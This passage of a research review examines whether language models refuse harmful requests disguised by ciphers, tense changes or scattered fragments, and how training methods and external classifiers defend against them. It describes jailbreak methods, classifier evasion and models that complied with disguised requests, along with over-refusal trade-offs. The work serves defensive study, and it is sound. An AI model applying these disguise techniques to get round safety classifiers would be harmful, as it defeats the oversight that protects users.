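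How much thinking helps may also depend on training. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied images that attackers had altered to mislead models. Extra thinking barely helped one reasoning model until the team retrained its image-reading part on attacked images. The same amount of extra thinking then helped considerably. If text works similarly, thinking will help most with the kinds of disguise covered in training. This is only an analogy, since a small change to an image's pixels is very different from a cipher that the model can decode.

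Thinking can make a model more likely to refuse, but it also makes the answer more useful to an attacker if the model complies. Jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 11.4 percent in its ordinary setting and by 7.7 percent at maximum effort.

### Whether refusal keeps pace

Comparisons across models give little evidence that greater capability alone makes a model more resistant to attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, apparently the one in which the institute found little link between capability and robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but not correspondingly harder to break. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded less often on larger models, but it covered only seven models, so the trend could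 easily be chance. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found no link between size and robustness among ten models, though extended reasoning made one model more robust. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that agents that did better work were more likely to carry out harmful tasks. These comparisons mostly concern attacks other than obfuscation, so they are indirect evidence about disguised requests.

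Fu and colleagues come closer to answering the question, because their models had to work out what each request meant. Fifteen models gave almost no harmful answers when they saw the full request. When they received only the pieces, with no other text, an average of 52 to 60 percent of replies were safe, depending on how the pieces fitted together. Difficulty reading the requests is unlikely to be the main reason for this drop. In the longest texts with the hardest arrangement, GPT-oss-20b correctly reconstructed all the harmless requests, but only 40 percent of its replies to the harmful ones were safe.

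In their results, the stronger of two models from the same developer was sometimes safer and sometimes less safe. In the simplest arrangement, without surrounding text, 27 percent of GPT-4.1's replies were safe, compared with 87 percent for the newer GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly safer than the smaller Haiku 4.5 when the pieces stood alone, but 14 to 23 points less safe in the longest texts. Sonnet may have complied more there because it was better at combining the scattered pieces. Haiku may have failed to combine some of them, and an answer that missed the point counted as safe.

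There is also evidence that stronger models resist. According to *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026), some agents decoded a hidden instruction, recognised it as an attack and stopped. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fixed obfuscation hardly worked on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although attacks that adapted to the models' answers did much better. The failure of fixed obfuscation is the best sign so far that highly capable models need not be easy to fool this way, but Fable's classifiers may account for much of the result.

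Even there, resistance did not grow steadily from one model to the next. On the two types of attack used against all three models, the success rate was 5.76 percent against Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent against Fable 5 and 8.19 percent against the newest, Fable 5.1. Two models that can read the same disguise can also differ greatly in resistance, as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet did with the alphabet Li and colleagues taught them. Stronger models do read more disguises and give better answers when a disguise works, which matches the first prediction. The second prediction is right that they can recognise more of the harm, especially with time to think, but whether they then refuse seems to depend more on what their developers trained them to do than on their capability.

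## Training experiments: can further training close the gap?

If refusals depend mostly on what developers train models to do, the obvious remedy is to train models on disguised requests too. How well further training works depends on the developer's goal. A developer might only want to fix one known transformation, such as a particular cipher. A more ambitious developer might train on many transformations in the hope that the model will resist others it has never seen. Developers might also skip the disguised examples and try to teach a principle, such as judging a request by what it asks for.

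Each experiment targets the gap that Li and colleagues measured between a model's behaviour on plain text and on transformed text. Training closes this gap if the model refuses harmful requests as reliably when they are transformed as when they are plain, and still helps with harmless requests in both forms.

### Fixing one transformation

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a very mild change of form, putting harmful requests in the past tense. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 requests up to 20 times, and counted a request as a success if any version got a harmful answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered none of the plain requests and 74 percent of the rewritten ones. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 1 to 88 percent. These models are long out of date, but the study also measured the drawbacks of repairing the weakness.

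Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They added varying numbers of ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They measured over-refusal with 100 borderline requests that are harmless but cover the same topics as the harmful ones.

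| Refusals as a share of the training material | Ordinary conversations added (approximate) | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The further training worked, and its effect carried over to requests not seen in training. The mildest version left about a quarter of the attacks working but raised over-refusal by only three points. The next one stopped every attack but made the model refuse more than a fifth of the borderline harmless requests. Every version used the same 394 refusals, so over-refusal rose because fewer ordinary conversations were mixed in with them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off, which seems likely because they used so little.

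The experiment shows much less about other forms. It tested the retrained models only on plain and past-tense versions of harmful requests. The future tense would have been a natural further test, since it had worked on a quarter of the requests before retraining. The borderline requests were apparently also in their usual form, so the test would have missed it if the retrained model had started refusing innocent questions about history.

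Changing a request to the past tense may also change what it asks for, which a cipher does not do. A historian, for example, might ask how people once did something. Some of the 74 percent may therefore reflect a reasonable, if too generous, reading of the request.

Li and colleagues' experiments with an invented alphabet do not have this problem, and they suggest the same conclusion. Training on refusals written in the new alphabet prevented most of the harmful answers, while training on refusals in plain English hardly helped. Training on a transformation evidently fixes most of the vulnerability to it, at least when the training examples are in the same form.

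Languages may be a partial exception. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite research in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages, and they suggest that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but must distinguish between tenses. But BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, an account of a small training project on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reports that translating the prompts was not enough. The model could be safe only in English or across languages, depending on whether the developer also translated the reasoning in the training examples.

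### Too many transformations to list

A developer can't repair every transformation separately. Consider only the ciphers that replace each letter of the English alphabet with another letter. The first letter has 26 possible replacements, the second has 25 left, and so on, which gives

26! = 26 × 25 × … × 1 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶

possible ciphers. A computer that trained a model on a billion of them every second would need about 13 billion years. And this is a single family of transformations, which leaves out rare languages, odd spellings, verse and everything else.

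Attackers can also combine techniques, and an attacker who can use or leave out each of 20 techniques has more than a million combinations. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa report that attacks on one open model, gpt-oss-20b, succeeded in one of seven categories of harm (14.3 percent) with a single technique and in five (71.4 percent) with a combination. With so few categories, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The techniques were also ways of framing a request, not ciphers. The study is a reason to test combinations, but it is weak evidence that models that resist single disguises fail when the disguises are combined.

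A model does not need to see every possible cipher if it can learn what they have in common, just as people learn to add without seeing every pair of numbers. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, showed how few ciphers this can take. They trained a small model of 85 million parameters to solve letter-substitution puzzles, in which the model sees only the enciphered text and must recover the original. They varied the number of different ciphers in training from 10 to 10,000, kept the total amount of training the same, and then tested the model on random ciphers that it had almost certainly never seen.

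With 1,000 training ciphers, the model did well in training but poorly on new ciphers, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training ciphers. With about 1,500, or about 4 in every 10²⁴ possible ciphers, it solved new ones almost perfectly. Somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500, a general method seems to have become easier for the model to learn than many special cases.

Shen and Smith taught their model only to decode, so their result doesn't show that safety training on a few thousand ciphers would cover them all. Decoding is an unusually favourable task because all the ciphers pose the same puzzle with the letters relabelled, and each training text has one right answer, which the model can reach only by working out the cipher. When the task is refusal, the model can often get the right answer without understanding the text. If every enciphered request in the training set is harmful,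 the model can get them all right by refusing anything in cipher, which is much simpler than decoding. A model that learned this rule would look completely safe in testing but be useless for harmless enciphered text, much like the Llama model in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

A developer can block this shortcut by including harmless requests in the same ciphers, so that the model can distinguish harmful requests only by their meaning. The model might then learn a rule that works for any letter substitution. It is unclear whether such a rule would extend to verse or to a rare language, since neither simply swaps one letter for another. Shen and Smith's result applies to new members of a family that the model has trained on, but attackers can use methods outside that family.

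### Teaching the policy itself

A developer can try to change how the model decides whether to comply, instead of adding examples of disguises. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, a method explained in its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024).

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives this model prompts that raise safety questions, along with the relevant safety policy, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out the poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it has to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the second model scores new answers against the policy. Older methods used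 written policies only to label good and bad answers, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels.

No step of this process mentions ciphers, but the chain of thought lets the model decode a request before deciding whether to comply. In an example from the announcement, a user encoded a request with a common letter shift and added instructions encouraging the model to comply. OpenAI's o1 decoded the text in its reasoning, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the policy and refused. Li and colleagues largely restored refusals by training models to follow much the same sequence, writing each request out in English first. A single transcript can't show how often o1 does this, though, and a cipher that is common on the web is among the easiest to decode.

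On fixed benchmarks, o1 balanced refusing jailbreaks with answering harmless prompts better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI also reports that the method generalized well to safety scenarios unlike those in training. The announcement compares the models only on safety and over-refusal, so it doesn't measure any loss of general skill from the method.

Results were worse for requests rewritten in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested these on two early o1 models and got harmful answers to 78 percent of them from o1-preview and 84 percent from o1-mini. Under a stricter grader, both rates were 50 percent, and many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much. The plain versions of the requests, however, had succeeded at most 3 percent of the time. The models' reasoning summaries often contained a warning that the request might be harmful, but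 the models answered anyway because it was about the past.

These models had apparently understood the wording and reasoned their way to answering. Deliberation helps when a request is hard to decode, because the policy is clear once the model knows what the request says, but it helps less when the new form leaves room for argument about what the user wants. With a strict cipher, the difficulty is in the decoding, so the past-tense result probably understates what deliberative alignment can do against ciphers. It may be a better guide to what deliberative alignment can do against changes of style.

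Some unsafe behaviour also seems to survive from before the safety training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a follow-up that uses open models, attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model. If that is right, the deliberation learned in safety training usually overrides the base model's older behaviour, but could fail to do so when text takes an unfamiliar form.

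### Training a model to agree with itself

Google DeepMind has tried a more direct method. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a model's own behaviour on plain prompts as the standard for its behaviour on altered ones, because a model that refuses a plain request but answers a disguised one can already produce the right response.

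Call the plain request x and its altered version T(x). The team first recorded the model's answer y to x. It kept the pairs in which the model refused x but answered T(x), which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs depending on the model. It then fine-tuned the model to give the old answer to the altered request, which means minimising

−log P(y | T(x)).

Nobody has to write an ideal refusal, and if the company changes its policy, it can record new answers from the updated model. A fixed collection of refusals would keep training the model on the old policy. The team also tried a second version, which trains the model's internal activity on T(x) to resemble its activity on x, without using the answer.

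The largest model in the study was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harmful answers, ClearHarm | Harmful answers, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Trained to match answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Trained to match internal activity | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

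Matching answers nearly eliminated harmful answers on ClearHarm, but afterwards the model refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Those prompts resemble attacks, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues also picked the final model by a score that rewarded large safety gains, and some milder settings led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts. They expect that adding harmless examples, which is standard in real training, would solve the problem, but they did not test this.

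Any loss of general ability from this training is harder to determine. Gemini scored 85.4 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after the training, compared with 90.3 percent for the model without it in the same paper's separate experiments on sycophancy. If both tests ran under the same conditions, the model lost about five points. The smaller Gemma 3 models lost nothing by the same comparison.

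The alterations in this study were mostly role play, extra text before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests with a harmful one among them. All of these leave the harmful request in plain words. The test set mixed alterations from training with new ones, and the results do not separate the two, so the 2.9 percent does not measure resistance to unseen forms.

Training on answers would work for ciphers without any change, since a program can encipher as many requests as a developer wants. Training on internal activity would be harder to apply. The DeepMind version compares the model's activity on the plain and altered prompts only over the text they share at the end. A cipher changes nearly every character, so there would be almost no shared text to compare.

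A June 2026 follow-up makes the method look less dependable. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-27B to give the same answers to plain and jailbroken versions of a prompt, and its attack success rate on ClearHarm went from 49 to 51 percent. Irpan and colleagues had used the same model, basic method and source of harmful requests, and their rate fell from 76.4 to 11.0 percent. The different starting points suggest that the two teams wrapped the requests in different jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. Either difference could matter, but a method that depends so heavily on such details has not taught the model a robust principle.

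The follow-up also tested whether consistency training against one problem helps with others. The jailbreak training that failed to stop jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy on one measure, although the training data contained no examples of sycophancy. Training against frustration, which taught the model to stay calm and keep working when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, made the model easier to jailbreak. The attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49 to 87 percent. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

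The model generalized the response but not the reason for it. The team found almost no change in general knowledge or conversation skills after any of this training, and its main results include no figure for over-refusal.

### Trick questions as safety training

In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tried to improve safety with training material that was almost entirely about other subjects. They used trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that recommends walking relies on the usual association between short distances and walking, and fails to account for the need to bring the car. The team hypothesised that a model that learns to disregard misleading cues in these questions will also recognise harmful requests when they are disguised.

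The 72,000 training examples were built from posts on a Chinese forum known for such puzzles. Training used two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher received each question with a note explaining the trap, while the student received only the question and wrote its own answer. At each token, training moved the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so that the student learned to detect traps without the note.

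The team then gave some of the models ordinary safety training on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The training data contained no jailbreaks. The results for Qwen3-8B, the largest of three models, are representative. An answer counts as unsafe here if an automated grader labelled it unsafe or controversial.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Unsafe answers, Strata-Sword | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, SafeDialBench | Harmless requests refused | Average score, five reasoning tests |
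|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 77% | 65% | 4% | 78.4% |
| Trick questions only | 30.5% | 47% | 59% | 2% | 78.5% |
| Safety training only | 23.3% | 65% | 59% | 6% | 77.5% |
| Trick questions, then safety training | 14.2% | 41% | 50% | 8% | 77.9% |

Across the three models, training on trick questions before safety training lowered the rate of unsafe answers in all nine comparisons, by 12 points on average. It also raised over-refusal by one or two points. Average reasoning scores did not drop much, but training on trick questions without safety training lowered two of the models' scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by about 5 and 7 points.

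This is fairly good evidence that one kind of training can build resistance to an apparently unrelated kind of attack. It is weaker evidence that the trick questions caused the resistance, because the comparisons don't separate the effect of the questions from that of the teacher-student method. The same method might have helped with ordinary questions. Of the 72,000 examples, 681 also touched on safety, and the team did not repeat the training without them. It ran each version only once.

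The team also looked at how the models reasoned about disguised harmful requests. After safety training, models that had practised on trick questions worked out what the user wanted about as often as models that hadn't. But they were 14 to 16 points more likely to let a safety rule decide the matter before they started planning a harmful answer. As the team had predicted, the practice seems to have given the model's own safety judgement more influence while barely changing recognition.

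Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of when this kind of training should carry over. They treat the change that a disguise makes to a prompt's surface as a movement in some direction, and ask how far it moves the model's internal representation of the request. In a simplified, linear model of the network, they show that

average shift ≤ ρ × [(cos α / κ) × √(E / μ) + L × sin α].

Here ρ is the size of the surface change, and E is the error that remains on the trick questions after training. The numbers κ and μ measure how varied the training questions were in surface and in meaning. L is the model's sensitivity to surface changes that training never covered. The angle α measures how far the disguise departs from the surface changes in the training questions.

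If α is zero, the training has covered the disguise, and lowering the error on trick questions tightens the limit on the shift. If α is 90 degrees, the first term disappears, leaving only L, which the training may not have reduced at all. In that case, as the team puts it, resistance is "not guaranteed by this training data." The team did not measure these angles for any real disguise, but its questions are all in ordinary writing, so a cipher probably lies at a wide angle to them. The formula therefore gives little reason to expect trick questions to help much against obfuscation in the strict sense.

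Another experiment used more elaborate safety training, where the model first learns to check answers for safety and is then trained with reinforcement learning. Without any trick questions, this reduced Qwen3-8B's unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 77 to 1.45 percent, and over-refusal fell slightly. The training had already achieved most of what trick questions could offer, so adding them lowered the average rate of unsafe answers across all models and tests only from 17.4 to 15.1 percent. On WildJailbreak, adding them raised Qwen3-8B's rate to about 4 percent.

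### Tests that fight back

The reported gains for deliberative alignment, consistency training and trick questions were measured on fixed collections of prompts written before each defence existed, usually to get past a different one. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works, designs attacks for it and changes them after each failure.

Results from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o show how misleading a fixed test can be. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried an older attack, which adds a computer-generated string to each request. It succeeded on 47 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 percent of requests to GPT-4o. Judged by the same grader, past-tense requests succeeded 47 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65 percent on GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was, if anything, more vulnerable to them. Testing only the older attack would have suggested that OpenAI had almost solved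 the problem.

The blogger thezvi raised the same concern about OpenAI's method in *On Deliberative Alignment*. The jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that do not deliberate, so thezvi expected new ones aimed at the chain of thought. OpenAI's later experiments on o1-preview and o1-mini partly supported this, since human testers and an automated attacker still succeeded when they could change their approach.

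Neither consistency training nor trick-question training faced an adaptive attacker in its main tests. Consistency training covers the alterations that the developer thought of, so an obvious first step for such an attacker is to try others. Against trick-question training, the formula suggests starting with disguises unlike any in the training questions.

Adaptive evaluation makes it hard to rank defences, because the result depends on the tester's skill and patience, and two teams attacking two defences will rarely put in the same effort. But a defence tested only against old attacks has passed a much easier test than the one it will face in use. Testers should also send harmless requests in every new form the attacker finds. Otherwise, a model that has learned to refuse all strange text will score best.

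### How far training could go

The best argument that training will be enough is that it has little to add. Current models can already read many disguised requests and already refuse most harmful requests in plain words, so they only need to connect the two abilities. A model that always works out the plain meaning before it decides does not have to learn to refuse in each of 4 × 10²⁶ ciphers separately, because a request decodes to the same English sentence in all of them. Li and colleagues closed much of the gap in small, old models by having them write that sentence out. Training data for this is easy to produce, since a program can put harmful requests and their harmless counterparts into any number of ciphers, and Shen and Smith's experiment suggests that the number needed may be in the thousands. The WildJailbreak result for Qwen3-8B also shows that unsafe answers can fall sharply without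 an increase in over-refusal.

But an attacker needs only one transformation that the model can read and safety training doesn't cover, and can search for it after training ends. Very good average performance across many disguises therefore offers little reassurance. Each new model can also read more forms of text than the last, so the developer has to make the model safe across more forms while keeping it useful in all of them. Methods meant to teach a principle have so far taught something narrower. Gemma learned to keep engaging, and the o1 models treated requests as acceptable because they were about the past.

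The optimistic argument seems right about most disguises, but it hasn't been shown to hold for all of them. Models learn to decode first through training, and a model that can work in a familiar cipher without translating it doesn't need to write the English sentence that would trigger its refusal. Retraining could make models skip the decoding step less often, but these experiments don't show that it would stop them from skipping it entirely. The evidence for the pessimistic argument is also limited, because most of the failures it relies on come from models that hadn't been trained on a wide range of disguises with harmless requests mixed in.

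A developer could narrow the disagreement considerably by training a capable model on thousands of transformations from several classes, with harmful and harmless requests in each, while leaving out at least one class entirely, perhaps verse or rare languages. Testers who knew how the training worked would then attack the model without separate classifiers protecting it, and would count refusals of harmless requests as carefully as harmful answers. If the model resisted attacks from the omitted class, it would have learned something close to a general principle. If it resisted only new examples of the classes it had trained on, such as new ciphers, developers would have to keep finding new classes of disguise before attackers did.

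## Tests of safeguards outside the model

A developer who can't train a model to refuse every disguised request can still use safeguards outside the model to check the conversation. How well these safeguards work depends on what they check. A cipher changes nearly every character of a request, but it doesn't necessarily change the answer, and the model still has to work out what the request means before it can help.

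| Safeguard | What it reads | Effect of a disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| Text-statistics filter | The characters of the request | Odd text stands out, but the statistic says nothing about meaning |
| Input classifier | The request | The classifier has to decode the request itself |
| Output classifier | The answer | Little, unless the answer is disguised too |
| Exchange classifier | The request and answer together | The request may explain how to read a disguised answer |
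| Activation probe | The model's internal activity | The probe can use whatever the model has decoded |

### Counting characters per token

The cheapest check makes no attempt to read the request. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, flag text that breaks into unusually short tokens. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model sees it. To build the tokenizer's vocabulary, developers start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, so that common words end up as single tokens. Enciphered words hardly ever occur in the sample, and the tokenizer has to assemble them from fragments. The filter computes

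characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags a prompt that falls below a threshold.

Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate the filter with 613 characters from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer turns the passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Shifting the letters leaves the length unchanged but raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92, so the filter passes the original and flags the shifted version.

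The full test used about 20,000 English prompts from public collections, along with five disguised versions of each, made using a letter shift, a reversal, altered spelling and two encodings. The filter correctly classified 99.7 to 99.9 percent of the roughly 120,000 prompts, using the best threshold for each of four tokenizers. The thresholds were chosen on the same prompts, but this can't have inflated the accuracy much because there was only one number to adjust for each tokenizer.

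Accuracy reflects both missed disguises and false alarms, and Zychlinski and Kainan give no separate false-alarm rate. For any one tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five disguises (99.6 percent for GPT-4o's), so nearly all the errors were probably false alarms on the ordinary prompts, which every comparison shares. Half the prompts in each comparison were ordinary, so an error rate of 0.4 percent means that the filter flagged at most about 0.8 percent of the ordinary ones. Across the four tokenizers, this upper limit ranges from about 0.4 to 1.2 percent.

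Even a false-positive rate this low is a problem if disguised messages are rare. If one message in 10,000 is in cipher, then out of a million messages the filter would catch the 100 enciphered ones and also flag about 8,000 ordinary ones. A flag would therefore be a poor reason to block anybody, but the filter would work well for choosing which 1 percent of messages a slower and more expensive classifier should examine.

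Real traffic also includes languages other than English. The measure worked much less well once Chinese and Arabic were included, because many tokenizers cut those scripts into short pieces too. Zychlinski and Kainan address this by running the text through a second, mostly English tokenizer, which splits a single Chinese character into several fragments. Decoding the fragments one by one produces more characters than the original text had, which indicates a different script rather than a cipher. This doesn't obviously help speakers of a rare language that uses the Latin alphabet. Their words probably break into short tokens as well, and the filter might well flag their prompts as attacks.

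A short disguised phrase inside a long ordinary prompt barely changes the average, so the filter can also slide a five-token window along the text. This gives an ordinary prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm, since a web address or an unusual surname might be enough. Zychlinski and Kainan give an example of the sliding window but report no error rate for it.

Some obfuscations barely change the statistic because they use ordinary words. These include verse, a change of tense, tactful paraphrase, and codes in which one common word stands for another. The filter is useful against ciphers, encodings and heavily altered spelling, but nearly useless against changes of style. It also can't distinguish a harmful enciphered request from a harmless one.

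### General-purpose content filters

Distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones takes a classifier that reads the text. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters against ten published jailbreak methods, using 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. One method enciphers the request and places it inside a piece of code. In the tests on GPT-4o, the filters responded differently to this disguise.

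| Filter | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised prompts flagged | Answers to disguised prompts flagged | Disguised attempts that passed both checks | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 10% | 59% | 41% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 39% | 85% | 13% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 0% | not applicable | 100% | 12% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 100% | 51% | 0% | 6% |
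| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 99% | 97% | 95% | 2% | 14% |

The first three filters recognised most harmful prompts in plain words but far fewer disguised ones, as many models do. For two of them, checking the answers made up for much of this drop in detection. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe text, flagged 39 percent of the disguised requests but 85 percent of the answers. GradSafe could not benefit in this way because it checks only prompts, looking for patterns in how a model's weights would change in response to them.

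InjecGuard did better on disguised requests than on plain ones, which suggests that it reacts to the disguise rather than the harm. PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt in the test, so its perfect score on harmful ones doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. The reasoning model o3 has the most convincing results, perhaps because it can decode a request before judging it. But Xin and colleagues didn't disguise their harmless prompts in the same way, a comparison that Zhang and colleagues made for models, so some of o3's 97 percent could also be a reaction to strange text.

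The share of attempts that passed both checks is not a success rate either, because it includes attempts in which GPT-4o refused or gave a useless answer. A separate judge counted only 71 percent of the disguised attempts as successful before any filtering.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak they tried can be detected by at least one filter. Their results support this, but a company has to choose its filters before it knows which attacks it will face. The jailbreak methods were also mostly built to fool a model without a filter, so an attacker who knew about the filter would probably do better. The best filter, o3, was expensive at nearly one cent per conversation, and it took about 250 times as long as Llama Guard.

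An approach that takes less compute is to decode known formats before classifying them. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier that does this for one standard encoding. In a test with a threshold of 0.25, it caught all 100 encoded harmful prompts but missed all 60 prompts from an attack that restructures requests instead of encoding them. With the threshold lowered to 0.03, it caught those 60 too and raised no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts, but a developer would have to know to lower the threshold before encountering the attack.

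### Training a classifier on disguised text

Anthropic trains its classifier to recognize many disguises in advance. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes restricted subjects, such as purifying banned chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A model without safety training generates requests and answers for both kinds of subject. The team then creates variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. They alter harmless examples in the same way so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything that looks odd. Another model generates further attacks for the training set.

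They train two classifiers on this material. One reads the request and also learns to block attempts to set up a code for the rest of the conversation. The other reads only the answer and estimates after each new token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

A prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet held up well in a bug-bounty programme. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to break it, for a reward of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants tried many methods, including encodings, but ciphers were apparently not the weak spot. The most successful reports relied mainly on innocent-sounding paraphrases and on very long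 answers that gained points from the automated grader.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more selective version to block information about chemical weapons. In an automated test, 86 percent of jailbreaks succeeded against a model with safety training alone, and less than 5 percent succeeded when the classifiers were added. The test set had 5,681 attempts, all using techniques and transformations missing from the transformed training examples.

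This experiment comes closest so far to showing whether training on some disguises protects against others, although it tests a classifier rather than the model that answers. Adding more kinds of transformation to the training data generally helped, and larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. But a new cipher may closely resemble those in the training set, and Sharma and colleagues don't report leaving a whole class, such as all ciphers or all verse, out of training. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

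The improved version refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. It also made the model 23.7 percent more expensive to run.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of prompts from the bug bounty against different parts of the defence, and found that the classifiers prevented far more harmful answers than safety training did. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of the prompts, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14 percent. An input classifier lowered it to 2 percent, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5 percent. The 16 percent figure is low because participants had often altered their questions until little harm was left in them.

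### Reading the question and answer together

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that attackers had found ways around this design. Some scattered a harmful request across harmless material, and others got the model to disguise its answer. These methods made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack that combined them and to 49 percent under another. The difference worried the team because it suggested that a better attack might preserve even more of the model's accuracy.

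An answer that uses everyday words in place of chemical names can look harmless unless it is checked together with the request that set up the substitution. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then repeatedly checks the whole exchange as the model writes its answer. This also helps with requests split into scattered pieces, since the model often has to put the pieces together in its answer, where the classifier can detect them.

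The exchange classifier cost half as much again to run as the older pair. To save money, the team next put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small one examines everything but blocks nothing, and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total. It can therefore afford many false alarms. In the final version, an activation probe takes over the first stage and refers about 5.5 percent of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines two scores:

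final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Paid red-teamers tried to get each of the four systems to answer eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
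|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses far less computing than the older pair. If the older pair used about as much as Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system adds less than 1 percent to the computing needed to run the model. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05 percent, or one query in 2,000, with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percent, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent.

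There is some evidence that the new systems are harder to break, but it is weak. The exchange classifier had about half as many high-risk jailbreaks per query as the older pair. With counts as small as 2 and 13, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two were equally robust. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20. The rewards and questions also changed between rounds, which makes the comparison less reliable.

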